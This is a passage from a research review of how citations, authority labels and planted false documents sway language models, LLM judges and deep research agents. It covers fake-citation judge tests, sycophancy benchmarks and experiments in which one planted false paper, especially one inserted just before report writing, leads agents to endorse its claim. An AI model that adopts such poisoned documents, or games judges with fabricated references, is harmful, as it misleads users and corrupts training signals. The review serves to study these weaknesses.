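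These null results may be weak evidence about the effect of authority. The researchers seem to report one error rate per tier, over true and false claims together. If a famous journal made a model five percentage points more likely to accept any claim, errors would fall by five points on true claims and rise by five on false ones. The combined rate wouldn't change, so the design would hide the effect the researchers were looking for. The same problem may affect the finding that Claude made no more errors with citations from the wrong field than with matching ones.

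Venue and author reputation swayed models that chose between papers to recommend, but here each prompt contains only one citation, so the model has nothing to compare it with. The author results also measure something different, since a surname's region of origin does not indicate the author's reputation.

The format of a citation mattered more than the prestige of its source. The error rate varied by 4 to 17 points between citation formats, depending on the model. Opening with "According to [source]" was the riskiest or second-riskiest format in five of the seven models, and giving only an author and year was the safest in six. Footnotes lowered the error rate by 2.63 points in Gemma 3 and raised it by 5.47 in Phi. For some models, then, the choice of format affects the error rate as much as the presence of a citation does.

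### Evidence of deference on single claims

Other work on single claims does suggest that models defer to sources, though its prompts name a type of source rather than a specific publication. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements made from exam questions in five languages. In one type of prompt, the user is a student who asks for search terms or study resources on a statement and says it came from a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the internet. In another, the user is a professor looking for papers.

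The models corrected statements from a textbook less often than the same statements from a friend. When they pushed back, they worded their objections more indirectly for sources with more authority. Overall, they pushed back in 65.3% of replies, and 29.4% of replies mixed criticism with praise or confirmation. A yes-or-no grader would have to mark each mixed reply right or wrong.

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, the study in the previous section, also found that models accepted false claims more often when a senior clinician confirmed them. This held in the simulated cases as well as in the pooled results.

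These studies may have reached the opposite result from the benchmark of Khurana and colleagues because their citations were less specific. "My textbook" and "a senior clinician" are vague and plausible, and they contain nothing to check. A named author in a named journal gives the model something specific to doubt, particularly when the journal belongs to the wrong field. FalseCite fits this explanation only partly. Its institutions are vague, but random pairings such as the World Health Organization on Led Zeppelin are implausible, and they still raised the measured error rate. No experiment has yet varied how specific a citation is while keeping its plausibility constant.

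### Citations as part of an argument

SycEval, a benchmark of how easily models give in to a user who disagrees, applies four levels of pressure: a plain objection, a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and, as the strongest, a made-up citation. A model that gives in more often at the strongest level might seem to be deferring to the citation.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a problem with this comparison. When the objection comes after the model's answer, at the two weaker levels the user only tells the model it is wrong, while at the two stronger levels the user also names an alternative answer. Naming an answer has a large effect by itself. When the researchers added one to the weaker objections and changed nothing else, the share of replies that adopted the user's answer rose by 14.1 to 48.9 points across five combinations of model and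 task.

In Llama 3.1 8B, naming an answer had an effect of 49.5 points when added to a plain objection and 47.5 points when added to a claim of expertise. The effect was only a few points at the levels with a justification or a citation, where the original wording already named an answer. A rise from the plain objection to the citation could therefore come almost entirely from the named answer. Comparing the made-up citation with the made-up justification is fairer because both name an answer.

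The position of a formatting instruction can change how often a model gives in to an objection. Moving the request for a short, fixed-format answer from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. The two instructions were worded slightly differently, and the models are small. Still, these shifts are as large as most of the citation effects on true claims, and the formatting instruction has nothing to do with authority.

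## Do LLM judges prefer answers that carry fabricated citations?

LLM judges change some verdicts when a made-up citation is added to one answer, but in the main early test, adding an irrelevant sentence about pasta changed about as many. There is clearer evidence on false endorsements by an authority, which pull judges towards wrong answers to factual questions but hardly affect their verdicts when the task is to pick the answer people liked better.

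Developers use LLM judges to rank models and to supply the reward signal for training new ones. A preference for citations would do the most harm in training, because a model rewarded for references could learn to invent them. Khurana and colleagues gave their grader the correct label for every claim, but a judge that compares two answers usually has no label and can't look anything up, so it has to rely on the text and what it learned in its own training.

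### Adding a source to one answer

In the basic test, an LLM judge picks the better of two answers, researchers add an invented source to one of them, and the judge picks again. If the verdict changes, the citation may be the cause.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, a study of bias in human and model judges. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), who built on the study in *Justice or Prejudice?*, say it showed that fabricated citations could make LLM judges less accurate. They automated the test and extended it to 12 kinds of bias, but did not include human judges for comparison. They considered human evaluation expensive and subjective.

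They had GPT-4 Turbo write fake sources in three formats and added each one in brackets to the end of an answer. The table shows their template filled in with an invented example.

| Part of the input | What the judge reads |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Does heating the soil at night make greenhouse tomatoes ripen earlier? |
| Answer A | Usually, but only by a few days, so growers have to weigh the gain against the heating bill. |
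| Answer B | Yes, tomatoes ripen earlier in warm soil. |
| Answer B with a book | Yes, tomatoes ripen earlier in warm soil. (Harland, R. (2011). Soil Warmth and the Ripening of Tomatoes, p. 212) |
| Answer B with a famous name | Yes, tomatoes ripen earlier in warm soil. (—Albert Einstein, 1934, in an interview on the topic of soil warmth) |
| Answer B with a web address | Yes, tomatoes ripen earlier in warm soil. (an invented address made of words such as "horticulture" and "tomato") |

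Ye and colleagues call the famous-name format a "quote", but it credits the answer to a made-up interview and contains no quotation.

The instructions told the judge to consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order and length. They didn't mention citations. The judge had to explain its comparison before giving a verdict. If it preferred answer A at first, it should still prefer A in every other version, because none of the additions contains evidence.

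In the paper's example, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges two answers to the question whether extreme poverty has risen or fallen in recent decades. Both say that it has fallen. Answer A explains why many people believe the opposite, and answer B gives World Bank percentages. The judge at first chose A for its extra context. When B included an invented web address, the judge chose B and called it more direct. Ye and colleagues say that the judge cited the fake source as its justification, but the printed explanation mentions only the World Bank statistics, which were in B from the start. The example could equally show that the judge's choice varies when both answers are decent.

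### Flips with no citation to blame

To allow for wavering, Ye and colleagues also ran the same comparison twice without changing anything. This gives two rates:

```
robustness rate  = pairs with the same verdict before and after the edit
                   / all pairs

consistency rate = pairs with the same verdict in two identical runs
                   / all pairs
```

The authority test used 150 pairs of answers from datasets of human preferences. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same. The last column comes from a separate test on 439 pairs from the same datasets, in which the researchers told the judge that one of the assistants loves eating pasta.

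| Judge | Nothing changed | Fake book | Famous name | Fake web address | Pasta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6% | 62.8% | 66.0% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 85.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 80.0% | 74.7% | 81.3% | 79.0% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 76.5% | 75.8% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 78.5% | 74.5% | 80.5% | 78.5% |

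On average, about 21% of verdicts flipped after a fake citation was added, but about 10% flipped when the judges were rerun on unchanged input, so roughly half of the flips are probably noise. The judges ran with some random sampling, which explains why identical runs could disagree.

A citation changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts about 24 percentage points more often than chance, GPT-4o's 14 points more often, and GPT-4 Turbo's only one point more often. With 150 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the test doesn't show a clear effect in GPT-4 Turbo or Claude.

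Fake web addresses caused the fewest flips in all six judges. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because addresses are short and familiar. Another possibility is that the book and the famous name look more like support for the answer.

The pasta result is the bigger problem for an explanation based on authority. The sentence about pasta flipped 21.5% of verdicts on average, almost as many as the citations did. The two rates were within about five points for five of the six judges, and the sixth, GPT-4 Turbo, flipped much more often for pasta. The comparison is imperfect because the pasta sentence stood outside the answers and the sets of pairs differed in size. Still, a judge that responds this strongly to a sentence about an assistant's taste in food may respond to a citation just because it is extra text.

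The robustness rate also counts a verdict that moves away from the cited answer the same as one that moves towards it. It therefore combines deference to citations with the suspicion of them that seemed to explain many of the errors in the citation benchmark of Khurana and colleagues. A clearer measure would be the share of verdicts for the cited answer before and after the citation is added.

Ye and colleagues found that judges were less stable on pairs from preference datasets than on pairs of factual answers. They suggest that the factual answers in a pair differ more in quality, so a bias is less likely to reverse the verdict. This is plausible, but they tested different biases on the two kinds of pair, and they tested authority bias only on the preference pairs.

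### Matters of preference and matters of fact

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) mainly wanted to know whether reasoning models make more reliable judges than ordinary models. They tested the effect of authority on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70B, and three ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. R1-70B is a reasoning version of Llama 3.3, and R1 and V3 belong to the same family.

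The preference data came from four collections of answer pairs, with the answer that people preferred counted as correct. The factual data were ten-option exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The researchers then added a statement in which an authority backed a wrong answer. They call these statements references, but in the sample in their paper a Harvard chemistry professor names an option, which is closer to the endorsements that Mammen and colleagues tested. In a separate experiment, they added a claim that most people had chosen the wrong answer.

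The table shows accuracy averaged over the five judges, and how it changed.

| Dataset | Type | Accuracy before authority | Accuracy after authority | Change with authority (points) | Change with claimed majority (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emerton-DPO | Preference | 66% | 74% | +8 | −38 |
| Orca-DPO | Preference | 71% | 73% | +2 | −26 |
| Py-DPO | Preference | 75% | 74% | −1 | −19 |
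| Truthy-DPO | Preference | 65% | 64% | −1 | −17 |
| Mathematics | Fact | 61% | 47% | −14 | −4 |
| Chemistry | Fact | 55% | 39% | −16 | 0 |
| History | Fact | 68% | 51% | −17 | −2 |
| Psychology | Fact | 77% | 66% | −11 | −2 |

Claims of authority lowered the judges' accuracy on factual questions, and claims of majority support lowered it on preference questions. A sensible person might treat the two signals in roughly the same way, since an expert should know more chemistry than a crowd, but a crowd is better evidence of what people like. The result also agrees with the medical study, where a senior clinician's confirmation raised acceptance of false claims and an appeal to popularity lowered it. But the researchers always attached the signals to a wrong answer, so following either one made the judges less accurate.

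Wang and colleagues suggest that judges are more inclined to believe an expert on fact-based questions because the content is specialised and technical. In R1's reasoning on one chemistry question, they found that the model started with the correct option, lost confidence because of the cited misinformation, and switched. R1's scores also fit the explanation that a judge is more easily swayed when it is less confident. It lost 3 points in mathematics, where it had been right 94% of the time, and 17 in history, where it had been right 69% of the time. How technical the subject is seems to explain less, since the five judges lost as much on average in history as in chemistry.

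The number of options may explain part of the contrast. When there are two answers and the authority backs the wrong one, a judge that rejects that answer picks the right one. When there are ten options, rejecting it rules out only one of nine wrong answers. A judge that follows the authority in some cases and rejects its answer in others could therefore have no net loss of accuracy on preference pairs and still lose a lot of accuracy on exam questions.

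### The eight-point gain

The most surprising result is that support for the wrong answer made the judges *more* accurate on Emerton-DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that an expert citation may prompt the model to check the claim more thoroughly, so that it sometimes rejects a wrong answer it would otherwise have accepted.

The gain from adding authority may largely come from a low baseline. The paper reports four experiments on Emerton-DPO, each with its own baseline. Average baseline accuracy was 66% in the authority experiment, compared with 73% in the majority experiment, 69% in the one on answer order and 75% in the one on distraction. With an authority statement added, accuracy was 74%, which is within the range the same judges reached without one.

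The problem is clearest with GPT-4o, which gained 14 points, from 66% to 80%, but had baselines of 76%, 78% and 80% in the other three experiments. The evidence for a real gain is strongest for R1, which reached 81% with authority and had baselines between 67% and 73%. The average gain is also closer to seven points than eight before rounding.

The evidence for losses on factual questions is stronger. In mathematics, chemistry and history, accuracy with the authority statement was 8 to 11 points below the lowest of the four baselines, though in psychology it was only one point below.

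### Whether reasoning protects a judge

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust than ordinary models on factual questions. Their results for the authority statement support this only in the DeepSeek family. Averaged over the four factual datasets, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 11 points with the authority statement and DeepSeek-V3 lost 22. In the Llama family, the reasoning model lost more, about 20 points against 14 for Llama 3.3. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, lost the least, at 6.5 points.

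The researchers also tried three ways to reduce the judges' bias: a prompt warning against specific biases, a general prompt to check for bias, and five worked examples of unbiased judging. In chemistry, these raised average accuracy under a false endorsement from 39% to 53%, 55% and 51% respectively. With no endorsement, the judges had scored 55%.

On Truthy-DPO, the two prompts had almost no effect, but the worked examples raised accuracy from 64% to 78%. The judges scored only 65% without an endorsement, so the examples must have done more than remove a bias. In the example printed in the paper, the professor endorses the wrong option. If the other examples follow the same pattern, a judge could learn to reject whichever answer has an endorsement, and that rule would always be correct in this experiment. The researchers didn't test the examples with endorsements of correct answers.

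### Labels that judges don't mention

An answer's stated author can also affect a judge's verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added a sentence about who wrote each answer. One answer might be introduced with "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field" and the other attributed to "an unknown source". They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They fixed the settings so that identical inputs should produce identical verdicts, which removes most of the noise that complicates the study by Ye and colleagues.

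Marioriyad and colleagues tested the "expert" label only with GPT-4o on ELI5. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as coming from an expert and its rival as coming from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 18 percentage points. The shift was 7 points when the "human" label replaced "expert". They therefore rank the labels in the order expert, human, language model, unknown.

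The 18 points may not all be credit for expertise. The other answer was labeled as "generated" by an unknown source, which sounds less trustworthy than no label. The results don't include a comparison without labels, or a direct one between an expert and an ordinary human, so we can't tell how much the expert label helped and how much the unknown-source label hurt. Schuster and colleagues had a similar difficulty with "No source available".

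A date had a bigger effect than the expert. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Giving some weight to dates may be reasonable for factual questions, but it makes little sense when the judge can already see both answers.

The judges had to give a short reason for each verdict. They wrote about clarity, fluency or completeness and never mentioned the labels. The published tables cover about 3,400 of these reasons, from 34 combinations of model, dataset and labels with 100 pairs each.

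This seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues, who call authority bias "explicit" because their judges openly favoured answers with citations. They don't say how often this happened, and their printed example doesn't clearly show it. The cues also differ. A citation is part of the answer, so a judge can defend it as a reason more easily than a label about the author. Models did mention prestige in some of their justifications when it was arguably relevant, as in the paper recommendations that Jinadu and colleagues studied.

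The output format may matter too. The judges in *The Silent Judge* had to give the number of the chosen answer before the reason, so the reason could not have contributed to the verdict. The zero shows that reading a judge's explanations won't reveal this bias, but it doesn't show what a reasoning model would write while still deciding.

### How people and judges weigh real citations

All of these experiments insert a cue into the input. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) instead took answers that already had citations and examined which features were associated with being preferred. They also compared models with people, which Ye and colleagues had avoided.

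The comparison required pairs of answers to the same question, with citations in both and a clear human preference. Only two datasets qualified. SciArena supplied 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, with majority votes from 102 researchers. ResearchQA supplied 169 pairs, judged by 31 annotators with PhD-level training. In both datasets, the human judges could open the cited sources.

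Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B, all open models, judged the same pairs in both orders. The researchers picked Skywork, a reward model trained specifically to judge answers, because it topped a benchmark for judging answers in RAG. The judges were prompted to consider "appropriate use of citations" but couldn't open the sources.

Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their *diversity*, which measures how evenly an answer spreads its citations over different sources:

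```
diversity = − sum over sources of share × log2(share)

4 citations, all to one source:          0
4 citations, split 2 / 1 / 1:            1.5
4 citations, each to a different source: 2
```

They then estimated how an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer on one feature grows by one standard deviation, with length and content held constant. The table shows the change in percentage points. *Mismatch* counts numbered citations with no entry in the reference list and entries with no matching citation. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

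| Judge | SciArena: diversity | SciArena: number | ResearchQA: diversity | ResearchQA: number | ResearchQA: mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | +1.8* | −3.6* | +11.7* | −6.5* | −10.1* |
| Llama 3.3 | +7.5* | −2.1* | +7.8* | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 | +5.2* | +1.4 | +8.8* | +1.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3 | +6.2* | −0.4 | +4.4 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| Skywork | +7.0* | −12.8* | +0.3 | −2.3 | +1.2 |

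No judge showed a significant preference for answers with more citations. People preferred fewer, and Skywork penalised extra citations heavily on SciArena. This is evidence against the idea that judges reward extra references, and it fits the null result for added references in ConflictingQA. Every answer had at least one citation, so the result doesn't rule out that judges value the first one.

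Citation diversity was the one feature that both model judges and people rewarded. On SciArena, the models rewarded it about three to four times as much as people did, but on ResearchQA, people rewarded it more than any of the models did. The models therefore don't consistently overrate diverse citations, and the difference between the two datasets is larger for people than for any model.

Content and length mattered more to most of the models. On SciArena, unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 9 to 18 points when the four models judged and by 4 points when people did. Greater length raised it by about 9 to 11 points with every model but Skywork, and had no significant effect with people. On ResearchQA, though, people favoured longer answers by 21 points, about twice as much as any model did.

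The mismatch column is the most relevant to fabricated citations. People penalised mismatches by 10 points, but the models showed no significant penalty. A judge could catch a mismatch without opening any source, by comparing the citation numbers in the text with the reference list. The models either missed these errors or gave them little weight. Hou and colleagues caution that all these estimates are correlations, and the ResearchQA figures rest on only 169 pairs from two answering models. At least 84% of the judges' verdicts stayed the same when the researchers asked them to reason step by step, and at least 97% did when they were told to disregard length.

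### What happens when the references are damaged

Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment on the ResearchQA pairs. They picked one of the two answers at random and damaged its reference list, but left the answer's text and numbered citations alone. They made four separate edits:

- replacing every publication year with a year in the future
- replacing every year with a random wrong year in the past
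- shuffling the words within each title
- swapping the web addresses between titles, so that each title had the wrong address

Giving the citations future years, wrong past years or shuffled titles made all four judges prefer the answer less often, by 5.9 to 20.1 points depending on the judge and the edit. Swapping the addresses reduced preference by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant only for Gemma and Skywork.

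Individual verdicts changed often. When a judge had picked an answer in both orders before its citations were damaged, shuffled titles made the judge switch to the other answer in at least one order in 36% to 46% of pairs, and wrong past years did so in 37% to 67%. These rates are higher than single-order flip rates would be, because they count a change in either order.

Judges read the reference list and react when it looks wrong, but the results suggest that they mostly don't check whether the references are valid. A judge can see that shuffled titles are nonsense and mark them down without knowing anything about the papers. Swapped addresses leave a list that looks normal but sends the reader to the wrong papers. This is the most serious fault for someone who wants to check a claim, and it had the smallest effect.

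The results for years are harder to explain. Every judge penalised wrong past years more than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, even though a reference from the future is impossible. Judges that tested dates for plausibility should have done the opposite. They may have remembered some of the papers and noticed the wrong years, or they may favour recent material. A wrong past year may make a source look out of date, while a future year makes it look very new. GPT-4o's strong preference for answers labelled 2025 fits the second explanation, but on SciArena none of the four judges significantly preferred newer citations. Hou and colleagues also say that citations in ResearchQA have no dates, so they left citation age out of that analysis. They don't explain which years they replaced. Perhaps only some reference lists contained years.

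The experiment has no harmless edit for comparison, such as reordering the references and renumbering the citations to match. The swapped addresses come closest. If any small change causes a drop of about 2 to 4 points, most of the drop from the other three edits comes from visible damage.

Hou and colleagues conclude that the experiments leave open how far judges base their preferences on valid citations. In the fabricated citations that Ye and colleagues used, a fake book has an author, a title on the right topic, a believable year and a page number, so a judge that marks down scrambled titles could still accept it. To test whether judges respond to validity, researchers would have to replace real references with well-formed fakes, keep everything else the same, and see whether their preference falls. Hou and colleagues recommend giving LLM judges tools to open the cited documents, as the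 human judges could. Without such tools, a judge can only recognise a fake reference from memory.

### Stronger judges and panels of judges

Most of these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on other biases. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 12% to 15% in several versions of MiniMax, a much stronger model. The bias caused by adding harmless padding fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. Across the eight judges, higher accuracy correlated strongly with fewer changed verdicts, though the comparison covers only one dataset.

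A fake citation also adds text to an answer, so if better judges are less sensitive to padding, some of the effect that Ye and colleagues measured has probably shrunk too. The part that comes from authority may not shrink in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 was by far the most accurate judge on Wang and colleagues' factual questions, but a false endorsement still lowered its history score by 17 points.

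Taking a majority vote among several judges is a common way to make verdicts more reliable. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, this helped little because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. If judges share a bias toward answers that look well sourced, their majority vote will have it too.

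## What happens when a research agent finds a false document that looks authoritative?

Research agents often adopt the false document's conclusion. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six agent set-ups by putting one false paper among their search results. On average, 54.7% of the final reports endorsed the paper's claim. This rate depended more on when the agent came across the paper than on the paper's apparent source, though both had an effect.

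### From one answer to a long report

Most of the experiments so far gave a model one input and recorded one reply. A *deep research agent* is a language model that splits a request into smaller questions, repeatedly searches, opens pages and takes notes, and then writes a long report. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the only tools it needs are ones to search the web, fetch a page, and stop. The agent has to reconcile the evidence from the fetched pages in its report. The best-known commercial versions are Gemini Deep Research, which Google launched in late 2024, and OpenAI's Deep Research, from February 2025.

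Suppose someone asks how to bring greenhouse tomatoes to market earlier. In its second search, the agent finds a false paper that claims to come from a national institute, which doesn't exist, and reports that heating the soil brings the harvest forward by 17%. The agent notes "soil heating: harvest 17% earlier (national institute)". Twenty steps later, it writes the report from this note without rereading the paper. Taking notes can help if the agent leaves out the false claim, but a note can also keep the claim and lose the details that would have made a careful reader doubt it.

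### A hundred tasks and 5,933 false documents

Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4 Pro invent one false conclusion with specific figures for each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, which *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes as PhD-level. One task asks how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion is that Gaussian 23, a chemistry program, gained a setting in 2024 that solves the problem and makes simulations at least 17.3% more accurate. The researchers checked all 100 conclusions against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed literature and confirmed that each was false.

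The same model then wrote up each conclusion in four styles (paper, news article, blog and social media post) for 15 invented publishers. Five publishers sounded world-renowned, such as the "MIT Quantum Simulation Center". Five sounded moderately reputable, such as regional institutes and trade journals, and five were obscure, such as hobbyist forums. This made 60 documents per task and 6,000 in all. Five models with web search judged every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five called misleading. After rewriting and manual screening, 5,933 remained.

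The agents were built on two open frameworks, DeerFlow, from ByteDance, and WebThinker, from an academic group. Each framework ran with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, making six configurations. The agents searched the web as usual, and the researchers inserted the false documents into the search results without publishing them online.

A report counted as an *adoption* only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own, not if it just quoted the claim or called the evidence uncertain. DeepSeek-V4 Pro graded the reports and matched the human verdict on 99.7% of a sample of 300, so its other roles in the experiment probably didn't distort the grading.

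### One document is usually enough

Without a false document, none of the reports reached the false conclusion. This was almost certain in advance, since no agent would invent the same software setting and the same 17.3% by itself. The 0% confirms that the reports took the false conclusion from the documents, but it doesn't measure how often the agents ordinarily make errors.

Average adoption rose from 54.7% with one document to 59.5% with two and 61.0% with three, then fell slightly to 60.3% with four and 58.3% with five. Repetition mattered far more in the experiment of Schuster and colleagues, where a second copy of a table added about 30 points. In that experiment, another source contradicted the repeated claim just as directly. There may be nothing on the web that contradicts a claim about a software setting that doesn't exist, so the first document can be enough to convince the agent.

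Because an agent can only adopt what it finds, Zhu and colleagues split the adoption rate into *reach* (the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved at least one false document) and the adoption rate within those tasks.

```
adoption rate = reach × adoption once found

Intern-S1-Pro in WebThinker:  0.720 × 0.764 = 0.55
Intern-S1-Pro in DeerFlow:    0.940 × 0.809 = 0.76
```

The table gives all six configurations, with up to three papers from world-renowned institutions in each run.

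| Framework | Model | Reach | Adoption once found | Adoption rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebThinker | Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| WebThinker | Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| WebThinker | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| DeerFlow | Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| DeerFlow | Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeerFlow | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |

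DeerFlow passes retrieved documents to the writing stage largely intact, whereas WebThinker compresses them and drafts the report section by section. Zhu and colleagues suggest that compression may filter out some false material. But the difference between the frameworks was statistically significant only for Intern-S1-Pro, and most of that gap arose because WebThinker found the false documents less often.

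The more capable models were not reliably safer. DeepSeek-V4 Pro scores highest of the three on a general index of ability but had the highest adoption rate in WebThinker. Qwen, which ranks in the middle on that index, was the most resistant in both frameworks.

### Institution, style and timing

To test the effect of the source, Zhu and colleagues changed either the publisher's standing or the document's style and kept the other at its default. The default document was a paper from a world-renowned institution. They also ran these tests on Gemini Deep Research. Its search can't be altered from outside, so they uploaded the documents as the user's own files and left online search on.

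| Feature varied | Version | Adoption, six open configurations | Adoption, Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institution | World-renowned | 61.0% | 54% |
| | Middling | 57.7% | 46% |
| | Obscure | 46.2% | 8% |
| Style | Paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| | Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| | News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| | Post | 37.5% | 28% |

All six open configurations adopted fewer conclusions from obscure publishers than from world-renowned ones. The difference between renowned and middling publishers was small, and two of the WebThinker configurations adopted more conclusions from the middling ones. Style had a larger and more consistent effect. Every configuration adopted the most conclusions from documents styled as papers and the fewest from those styled as posts.

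Gemini responded much more strongly to the publisher, with a drop of 46 points between the top and bottom publishers. The researchers supplied the files directly, so differences in how often a search finds a document probably don't explain this drop. Gemini also needed more material. It adopted the conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, then stayed between 50% and 56%. Online search may have given it more to weigh a single file against, but the published results don't test this.

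The position of a false document in the search results hardly mattered. On average, agents adopted the false conclusion 66.2% of the time when the false documents were at the front of the list, 65.5% when they were ranked by relevance, and 64.5% when they were at the back. But in *What Gets Cited*, models given two sources nearly always cited the one listed first before the other. Citation order and adopted conclusions are different outcomes, and an agent that collects notes from ten results has less reason to stop at the top one.

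Timing had the largest effect. Adoption was 40.5% when the documents appeared only in the first search, 44.2% when they could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when the researchers appended them to the last results before the agent started writing. WebThinker had a lower adoption rate than DeerFlow when the documents appeared only in the first search (27.7% against 53.3%), but not when they were added at the end (87.7% against 83.3%).

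Zhu and colleagues attribute the low adoption rates for false documents found early to later research, which can challenge or displace a false claim. An agent that loses a claim in its notes hasn't rejected it, and much of the early resistance seems to be displacement of this kind. When the document appeared just before writing, every configuration adopted the false conclusion in at least 77% of reports. Moving the document to the end of the research raised adoption by 45 points, three times the gap between the most and least prestigious publishers.

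### What changed along with the source

The instructions for writing the documents set target lengths of 1,200 to 2,000 words for a paper, 700 to 1,100 for a blog, 450 to 800 for a news article and 120 to 300 for a post. Adoption falls in the same order. A longer document has more room for figures and arguments, and it may also match more of the agent's searches. The papers also had a methods section, results and a list of references, whereas the posts had to state their numbers bluntly without citations. The 23.5-point gap between papers and posts therefore combines the look of a scholarly paper with length, in-text references and apparent evidence. The news articles had to quote a named expert from the publishing institution, yet they were adopted less than blogs, which had no such requirement. If an expert's name helps here, length or style outweighed it.

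The comparison of institutions is cleaner, because the instructions required equally good writing at every level and allowed only the publisher and its web address to change. But the default style was the academic paper, so an "obscure" document was a full scholarly paper, with abstract and references, under the name of something like a hobbyist forum. That mismatch may look suspicious. The style test has the opposite mismatch, with a world-renowned institute publishing a chatty forum post. Zhu and colleagues give no result for the ordinary case, a short post from an obscure forum.

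The false conclusions could also contain authority cues. In the chemistry example, every version states that a 2025 review in *Nature Catalysis* found the new setting the most reliable method, and that 92% of research groups in the field use it. Even a forum post with this text cites a prestigious journal. If many of the 100 conclusions contain such cues, the gap of 14.8 points between renowned and obscure publishers understates how much a source's prestige can matter, because the obscure versions contain the cues too.

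Every document also seems to have a named publisher, so the experiment can't show whether a renowned name raises adoption above that of an unlabelled page or an obscure name lowers it. The planted documents are all relevant and false, too. In ordinary use, an agent that gives more weight to renowned institutions might write better reports, because real documents from such places are more often right. Measuring this would require planting documents with true conclusions under the same range of publishers.

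### The same models call the documents misleading

DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, the models that drove the agents, were among the five that checked the documents, so each had classified every document in the experiment as misleading. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recognising a misleading document in isolation isn't enough, and that agents need to verify evidence throughout their research.

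The unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it looks because only documents that all five checkers rejected entered the experiment. If a checker called a document real, the generator rewrote it until all five rejected it or the attempts ran out. The instructions also steered the checkers toward rejection by warning that forged web addresses are common in synthetic collections, and by allowing the verdict "misleading" whenever a search found no support for the specific claim. The researchers report no test on true documents, so a checker that rejected everything would have passed.

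Still, the two tasks differ in ways that may explain part of the contrast. A checker reads one document, knows that it may be forged, and has to search for support before answering. An agent in the middle of a project is looking for material that answers the user's question, and the false document does so unusually well. Even its search preview was written to state or imply the false conclusion. When the researchers prompted the agents to verify their evidence, or had a second agent check the finished report, adoption usually fell but stayed well above zero.

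The gap resembles one that Schuster and colleagues found between the sources a model calls credible and the sources its answers follow.

### A forum post, a trade review and an audit report

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests the effect of the source with one false document per task, and it controls more closely what the agent finds. Its 100 tasks use invented business records. In one, the agent must work out which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all its March shipments on time. No true document gives the answer, so the agent must combine several records, and two separate chains of records lead to the right supplier. The false document is a short review in a trade publication that directly names the wrong supplier.

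GPT-5.4 answered 81.7% of the tasks correctly without the false document and 15.7% with it. Three other strong models lost between 70 and 88 percentage points. The agent also searched 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and it collected a complete chain of records in 16 tasks instead of 45.

The researchers then changed the form of the false document for GPT-5.4. The table covers the 81 tasks that the model had solved in a single baseline run without the false document.

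| Form of the false document | Wrong answer adopted | Runs that retrieved the document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous forum post, hedged wording | 54.3% | 99 of 100 |
| Review in a trade publication | 84.0% | 100 of 100 |
| Official audit report | 82.7% | 94 of 100 |

Retrieval can't explain the gap between the post and the review, because the agent found both almost every time. The post's hedged wording might explain it, since hedging gives a reader good reason to discount a claim, whoever wrote it. The audit report, which had the strongest authority cues, did no better than the ordinary trade review.

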